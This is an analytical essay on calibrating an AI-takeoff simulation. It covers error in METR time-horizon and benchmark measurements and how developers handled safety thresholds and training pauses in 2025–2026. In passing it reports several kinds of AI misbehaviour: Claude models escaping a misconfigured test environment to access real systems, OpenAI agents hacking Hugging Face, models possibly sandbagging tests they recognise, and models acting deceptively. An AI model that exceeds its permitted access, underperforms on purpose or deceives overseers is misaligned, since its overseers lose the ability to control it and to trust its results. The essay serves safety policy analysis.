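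METR defines an AI's *time horizon* as the length of the tasks that the AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR estimates this from about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI, METR fits a curve to the success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence interval for a time horizon often runs from half to twice the estimate. Horizons grow exponentially, so the error is easiest to measure in doublings. An interval of one doubling either way means a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings.

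The strongest models have much wider intervals. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, and the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the model's 98 percent success rate on 82 easy tasks of under four minutes added almost no information.

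By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the two standard deviations correspond to about two and three months of progress.

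A simulation also needs to know how much of this error carries over from one test to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains a useful clue. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last third and METR runs each task six times. The variance in a task's measured success rate then has two parts:

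```
which task it is:      1/3 · (1 − 0.5)² + 1/3 · (0 − 0.5)²  = 0.167
luck in six attempts:  1/3 · 0.25 / 6                       = 0.014
```

About 92 percent of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. The next model is tested on the same tasks, so most of this error belongs in the shared part of the simulated score. METR's tests therefore seem closer to the earlier example with fully shared error, in which missed alarms were more common.

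*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, as one would expect if the error moved all the models together. A trigger based on how fast the horizon is growing would therefore avoid much of the error that affects a trigger based on its level, though not all of it. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

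Some of the error is specific to one model. If METR leaves out the tasks it has published, most horizons change by 5 to 10 percent, but that of Opus 4.6 falls by 40 percent, from 12 hours to about seven. The model did unusually well on a handful of public tasks about optimisation. Longer tasks also take over as models improve, so an old error gradually stops mattering. A shared error that drifts slowly represents this better than one that lasts for the whole run:

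```
at each test:  b = r·b + √(1 − r²) · Normal(0, shared_sd)
```

If r is 1, the evaluation error is the same for every model, and if r is 0, each model's error is independent of the last. Nobody has measured r, but the calculation for GPT-5 suggests that it is high for models that follow each other closely.

There is less reason to shift the average. METR finds that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an expert's guess within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. A rough correction lowers the horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler also counts the people who tried a task and failed, which raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The two corrections nearly cancel, since each is about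 half a doubling and they go in opposite directions.

### Scales with uneven steps

Doubling the time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the range where difficulty barely rises, a small improvement in capability would produce a sudden leap in the measured horizon.

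*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that on every measure of AI capability, a one-point gain in score can reflect a large or a small gain in ability. A modeller who maps a score onto Gan's scale from 0 to 1 should at least try both a straight and a curved mapping.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, is a real counterpart to the single index suggested by the AI Futures Project. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale by comparing models that have taken several of them. A benchmark is most informative when models get about half the questions right. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on one difficult maths benchmark fixes a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95 percent fixes it only to within about 4. An error of 4 points is as large as the gap between GPT-5.6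 Sol, at 162, and GPT-6 Astra, at 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

More benchmarks narrow the interval, but they don't determine which abilities the index should measure. Lee puts OpenAI's Astra at 170 for maths and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software. A rule requiring a pause at 165 would stop only OpenAI if it used the general index, and only Anthropic if it used the software index.

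### Mistakes in the marking

Statistical intervals assume that the tests mark each answer correctly. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that uses hidden tests to grade a model's code. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the problem never mentioned.

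The 59.4 percent fault rate applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of the full benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Near that ceiling, the benchmark can't measure how much better a stronger model is.

Memorisation, by contrast, raises the score. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. The two errors may not cancel out, because memorisation depends on what each developer used for training.

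OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents put it at 4.1 percent. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so a threshold set on this benchmark would soon have needed a harder test. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3 percent score came from broken ones.

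Reference answers can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from experts and marked only the final answers. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A team that trusted the answer key would have underestimated the strongest model most, because weaker models rarely got far enough to expose the errors.

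Chandra and colleagues ran each AI system through the problems only once. If the problems are treated as a random sample, a score of 98 percent on 50 problems has a 95 percent interval from about 90 to nearly 100 percent. A second run on the same problems would reduce only the uncertainty from chance variation between runs.

### Occasional and reliable success

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks 50 percent of the time, but its success rate reached 80 percent only for tasks a little over an hour long. That gap is about 3.4 doublings, or a year of progress at the recent pace. Its size depends on the curve fitted to the results, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve. When METR counted all results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the task length for a 50 percent success rate fell to nine hours,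 and the length for 80 percent rose to just over two.

The right standard for a trigger depends on the danger. An AI that runs a company's research has to work reliably, so a test of occasional success would start the pause early. A test of reliability would start the pause late if the danger is a criminal who can try repeatedly, because one success may be enough.

Retrying helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. For GPT-5, which always succeeds at some tasks, never at others, and sometimes at the rest, the figure is about 62 percent. The program should therefore decide once per run which tasks the model can do at all, then randomly draw the outcome of each attempt.

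### Prompting and tools

In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues ran every system with and without web search, which shows how much that tool changes the scores. The systems could all write and run programs in both cases.

| System | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
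| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The average gain is 0.6 problems, or about one percentage point, well within the error of a single run. The models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. METR's choice of software for running models may also matter little. A reader commenting on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR found no significant difference between its own software and the commercial tools Codex and Claude Code.

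Both comparisons start from a competent setup, so they don't show how much a poor one would miss. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one physics problem in one run because it repeatedly reached its output limit, but solved it in the other. Chandra and colleagues used ordinary consumer tools and note that specialised ones have succeeded in mathematics. Neither comparison covers further training, which anyone with a model's weights could try. A modeller can use a small bias for ordinary differences in prompting and tools, but should add a separate scenario for stolen or published weights.

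Models may also recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them, which would make the scores too low.

### Jumps between models

Gan's capability curve is smooth, but testers measure one model at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's time horizon estimate rose from just under five hours to 12, or 1.3 doublings. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the interval for Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the estimate for Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

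A test can make a jump in capability look larger if the model has to complete a whole task to pass. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time will finish about 1 percent of its attempts, and one that completes each step 99 percent of the time will finish 82 percent. Recording how many steps a model completes would reveal the improvement earlier.

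If a simulated company tests only finished models, it can't detect capability gains until the next release. With releases two and a half months apart on Gan's full-speed path, a model could pass at month 14 with a capability of 0.41 and its successor could reach 0.67. The evaluation also takes time, usually at least one to two weeks for METR. If a model has just crossed 0.5, two weeks of further development raise capability to about 0.55.

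### Test scores and real-world help

Most benchmarks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, which makes them easier than ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Human maintainers would reject half the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

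The largest estimate of the gap comes from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. Some of that ratio is not test error, because the tasks and the standards for success differ between the two sources. The gap still matters a great deal for a takeoff simulation, because Gan's scale is meant to describe what AI can really do in research.

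Trials with people measure AI assistance more directly, but a small trial can miss a large effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI assistance made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

The size of the effect such a trial could miss depends on how many people would succeed without AI. The figures in the next table are for two groups of equal size and the usual 5 percent significance level.

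| Success rate without AI | Rate with AI that the trial would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 72% |

If the rate without AI were 5 percent, the trial would fail to detect a doubling to 10 percent nearly four times in five. Karnofsky's example of a weapons tripwire is a 10 percent chance of success, so a trial of this size could easily fail to detect an increase that reaches the tripwire. A simulation should treat a null result like this one as weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

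The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. During takeoff, results delayed that long could arrive after it has ended. In Gan's scenario, capability is 0.29 at month 12. If researchers tested that month's model and reported six months later, takeoff would already be over.

### Values for the simulation

To use these errors in Gan's model, the modeller has to decide how many doublings of the time horizon separate capability 0 from capability 1:

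```
error in capability = error in doublings / doublings in takeoff
```

At the recent pace, there would be five doublings in 18 months. But research accelerates in Gan's scenario, and the full-speed company makes as much progress in 18 months as it would in 81 months at its starting pace, which would be about 22 doublings. Dividing the usual standard deviation of 0.5 doublings by these totals gives 0.10 and 0.02. For a model near the top of METR's suite, the corresponding values are 0.19 and 0.04. The earlier value of 0.1 was reasonable, but a modeller should also try values at least twice as large and several times smaller.

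Errors in test scores must also be converted into doublings of task length. The tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed with 80 percent success were 3.4 doublings shorter than those it completed with 50 percent success, so nine percentage points correspond to roughly one doubling. Other benchmarks will have different rates.

The direction of a bias matters at least as much as its size. If scores are 0.2 too low, a pause set for 0.5 starts at a true capability of 0.7, the highest of Gan's break-even levels. If scores are 0.3 too high, the pause starts at a true capability of 0.2, which delays development but lowers the risk in that scenario. The biases below come from different tests and partly overlap, so the modeller should run them as separate scenarios rather than add them up.

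The table assumes ten doublings in takeoff. The errors and biases would be twice as large with five doublings and half as large with 20. The lags and the jump come directly from Gan's full-speed path.

| Finding | Model input | Size on the capability scale | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, typical model | Shared random error | Standard deviation 0.05 | Either |
| Choice of tasks, model near the top of the suite | Shared random error | Standard deviation 0.09 | Either, but the largest errors are missed alarms |
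| Luck in repeated attempts | Independent random error | Standard deviation 0.01 to 0.03 | Either |
| Errors in human completion times | Shared bias | About 0.05 each way | Roughly cancels |
| Tests that reject correct solutions | Shared bias | Up to 0.2 too low | Missed alarms |
| Memorised answers and weak tests | Shared bias | About 0.1 too high | False alarms |
| No web search | Shared bias | About 0.01 too low, up to 0.07 for one model | Missed alarms |
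| 50 percent success instead of 80 percent | Shift in the threshold | About 0.3 | False alarms if the danger requires reliability |
| Benchmarks compared with real work | Shared bias | Up to 0.5 too high | False alarms |
| New model every two and a half months | Jump | From 0.41 to 0.67 | Late pause |
| Two weeks to run an evaluation | Lag | 0.05 just above the threshold | Late pause |
| Six months to run and report a human trial | Lag | From 0.29 to the end of takeoff | Late pause or none |
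| Human trial with 153 people | Chance of a missed alarm | Nearly 80 percent if AI doubles a 5 percent success rate | Missed alarms |

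## What happened when real thresholds were reached

No AI company is known to have stopped capability research as soon as a test score reached a threshold, which is how the pseudocode models a pause. When a model reached a threshold in its developer's safety policy, or came close to one, the developer usually released it with extra safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did halt parts of their training in 2026, but only for weeks, and mostly after their models had broken into real computer systems.

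News reports often call any of the following responses a "pause", but they have different effects in Gan's equations:

- *Added safeguards*, such as filters that block answers about weapons, leave the research share x unchanged. They also do little to Gan's hazard, which covers loss of control, not misuse.
- *Limited release* keeps a model from most customers. The company's own staff still use it, so U, the capability of the strongest model in use, stays the same.
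- *Withdrawal* takes a model out of use and lowers U, unless staff keep using it.
- *Halted training* sets x to zero if all capability research stops, and only lowers x if some of it continues.

### What the companies promised

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes an if-then commitment to halt development that METR and its advisers proposed to developers in early 2023. An escape clause let a developer continue if it believed that other people's AI had already made the risk intolerable and that stopping would make things worse, but it then had to warn the authorities and call for state intervention.

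Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became too capable for those protections, and allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises a delay mainly when it has a clear lead and considers the danger serious.

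Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It also cited ambiguous test results, governments' failure to pass the rules it had hoped for, and protections that no company can achieve alone, such as security against a determined state. Painter told *Time* that he worried about losing clear thresholds, because danger could then grow slowly without any single moment that causes alarm. Competition from rivals was foreseeable in 2023, so it is a weak excuse for not keeping a promise that seemed to apply regardless of what they did.

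OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical". Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it is supposed to halt further development. That version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

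Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model got close to a dangerous level before protections were ready, the company could pause development or release, or add other measures, such as more precise tests. In 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

All three developers have therefore made their promises depend partly on their rivals. A compliance curve that depends only on the company's own capability leaves this out. In a simulation with a follower, the chance of a halt should also fall as the follower gets closer.

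### Eight cases

| Case | What was measured | How certain it was | What followed | How long the halt lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Help with cyberattacks | Reached an early-warning level below the threshold | More tests, faster work on safeguards | No halt |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with biological weapons | Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing | Added safeguards | No halt |
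| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Help with biological weapons | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Added safeguards | No halt |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | No company threshold | Does not apply | Withdrawal by government order | 19 days |
| Claude models, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Certain | Some training halted | Several weeks, longer for some of it |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Ability to attack computer systems | "Cannot rule out" a crossing, later rated Critical | Some training and internal work halted, then limited release | Two weeks for one kind of training |
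| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Help with novel weapons | Judged below the threshold | No pause | No halt |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No threshold | Does not apply | Start of training delayed | At least six weeks |

The first three cases show that developers act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. The company released the model on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 protections, which included filters that check conversations as they happen and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

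The protections were in place, so the policy did not call for a pause. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A modeller who checks only whether the required safeguards were ready would miss that the requirement had just become easier to meet.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology on similar grounds and released it the same day. Google DeepMind responded to its early warning by speeding up work on its safeguards. In the terms used for simulated triggers, all three developers had a safety margin, which they used to finish their protections rather than to pause.

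The lack of a pause for Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model was below the threshold or the tests failed to detect that it had crossed it, so this case reveals little about whether Anthropic would keep a promise.

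### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a real test of the rule in the pseudocode, because OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level, not just safeguards before release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but continued assessing the model, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026). Li describes this as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model's development over security.

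OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, link this pause to a different event, the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, cites both the hack and the preliminary evidence about Astra, so this case doesn't show how much OpenAI would have paused over a test result alone.

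By 1 September, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly but give only a small group of testers its full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In October, Chandra and colleagues published results for Astra on physics problems, obtained with ordinary consumer tools. By mid-November, OpenAI had a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the best evidence for the Critical rating came only in December, when the UK AI Security Institute concluded from its own tests that the rating was right for both models.

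Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "until". Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard is. A partial halt, followed by tighter security and more monitoring, arguably meets that requirement. But someone simulating the 2025 framework would probably have set x to zero for months, and that didn't happen. OpenAI controlled both the trigger for a halt and the condition for resuming, and it had a very valuable model waiting.

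### Halts that no threshold caused

Anthropic's August halt followed three incidents described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In each, Claude models running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained access to real systems. The company paused riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some stayed paused until staff had reviewed it or updated the monitoring.

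Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job. A modeller could use this as a real example of a resumption condition, though it applied to people rather than a model. They also report that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. A simulated company that did the same would lose some of the measurements its trigger depends on, just after learning that its models are more dangerous than it thought.

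The government ordered the only withdrawal in the table. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November. In a simulation, such an order is best treated as a separate event with its own probability. It can take models out of use without stopping the training of new ones, and a company can't plan for it by watching its own test scores.

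Anthropic delayed training its next model without being prompted by a threshold or an incident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company moved the initial training stage from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change has many causes, but investors evidently did not regard a delay of that length as a disaster.

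Anthropic has also held back finished models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It also limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. The limit on internal use matters more for takeoff because, like OpenAI's limits on internal work with Astra, it directly reduces how much a new model can contribute to research.

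### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up, but that this did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but pacing the frontier would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic unilaterally made a promise of that kind in 2023 and has since withdrawn most of it, and Amodei now wants the law to impose it on every frontier company.

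Under the proposed speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one its chief executive wants for all developers, so a simulation that bases a company's behaviour on its policy recommendations may misrepresent what the company would do.

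A waiting period is a shorter version of the nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project has simulated. In Gan's equations, calculating research productivity from a model that is 14 days old delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by about three weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets similar results with the AI Futures Project's own model:

| Measure | Delay of a superhuman AI researcher | Delay of top-expert-dominating AI |
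|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. The longer wait is assumed to begin in January 2027 and to apply to every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous. The 14-day wait has to last throughout takeoff. Gan calibrated his model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be.

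Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in training pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but suspects that this is slightly too low. The delay affects one training run, while researchers keep developing ideas and improving existing models. In Gan's equations, stopping all capability research for six weeks delays the end of takeoff by about two weeks if the halt comes at the start, and by more than five weeks if it comes at month 16. A modeller who reads "six-week pause" in the news and sets x to zero for six weeks could therefore overstate the pause's effect several times over.

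Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, similar to the supervisors regulators place in banks. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has begun working with some, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture. They don't slow anything down by themselves, but in a simulation they would shorten the detection lag because they can watch training instead of waiting for a finished model. They would also make it harder for a company to dismiss an alarm, as long as they are free to report it.

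Critics consider the proposals too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from loss of control. Six 14-day waits would then delay loss of control by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows.

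Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum for frontier safety, let states go further, and not weaken liability for harm. He objects to the premise that good practices and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which in his view Amodei asserts without argument. He also rejects the "Race to the Top", Amodei's theory that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, because Anthropic would have to stay in the lead, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes keeps its word when doing so is to its disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't.

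Much of this dispute is about the size of m, which in Gan's model is the safety knowledge that a month of slower development produces. If Amodei is right about today's models, m is high and a year or two of slower development would help greatly, whereas Mowshowitz and Lifland's view implies that m is so low that the delays now proposed would hardly matter.

### Do thresholds drift?

Some critics suspect that developers will always find the next threshold more reasonable than the one they have just reached. They propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which developers would do now what they would have promised to do several years ago. A commitment written in 2020 might well have required a pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come very close. In the critics' view, a developer should restrict a system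 that looks potentially dangerous without waiting for proof, even if the particular case is debatable.

The reply is that the early thresholds were too low. People writing in 2020 had no capable models to test, so they chose behaviour that sounded alarming, and the first models to show it were too weak to do much harm. Amodei makes a related point about 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. He thought that studying the models of that time to prevent later misalignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On this view, a halt triggered by a very early threshold would have delayed progress by years, and researchers would have learned little from it.

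I think both sides describe something real, and the timing of a revision helps to tell them apart.

A revision to a threshold deserves more suspicion when it comes just before the old rule would take effect than when it comes early and reflects new evidence about the danger. Anthropic's record is mixed by that standard. It applied its ASL-3 threshold before it was sure Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but it loosened the matching security standard eight days before the launch.

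Even one round of drift can make a simulated pause worse than no pause. Suppose a company in Gan's scenario tests monthly and its alarm goes off at month 16, when capability is 0.60. If it pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety and leaves the model in use, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent. If it instead raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it pauses a month later, at a capability of 0.75, and the same pause leaves an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Without any pause, the chance is 75 percent.

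### What to put in the model

An if-then commitment requires a halt only if the safeguards aren't ready when a model crosses the threshold. A simulation therefore needs the probability that they are ready and the probability that the company stops if they aren't. In four of the eight cases, a developer reported that a model had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold or an early-warning level. In three of those four, the developer carried on with safeguards in place or on the way. Only Astra tested whether a company stops when safeguards aren't ready, and the result was a partial halt.

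A modeller who starts with no opinion, treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would update as follows:

```
safeguards not ready:            (1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 33%
full halt if they aren't ready:  (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 33%
full halt at a crossing:         0.33 × 0.33       = 11%
```

The 11 percent is little more than a placeholder, because the second probability rests on a single case and could easily be anywhere from close to zero to more than 70 percent. Developers also decide which crossings to announce, so the cases are a selected sample, and the three companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent evidence. All the cases come from before the Automated Coder, when safeguards against misuse were the main requirement. Protections against loss of control may be much harder to finish on time, so a halt would be required more often, but the value of the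 models would also make halting more expensive.

The record better supports partial halts than full ones. A forecast could lower x for a few weeks after an alarm or an incident, and set it to zero in only a minority of runs. Incidents need their own trigger because they have stopped more training than test scores have.

The length of a halt is just as uncertain. The halts in training lasted two weeks, several weeks and at least six weeks. If "several" means four, an exponential distribution fitted to these has a mean of about six weeks, which implies that a halt has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of lasting a year. Three short halts can't justify that much confidence, so a distribution with a longer tail is safer.

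The difference matters because short halts achieve little in Gan's scenario. A complete six-week halt at the start of takeoff, with the research compute moved to safety work, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, while a 12-month halt lowers it to 15 percent. No pause on record resembles the 12-month halt. A modeller who includes one should attribute it to a law or an international agreement and estimate separately how likely that is, instead of assuming that a company will extend its own pause from weeks to a year.
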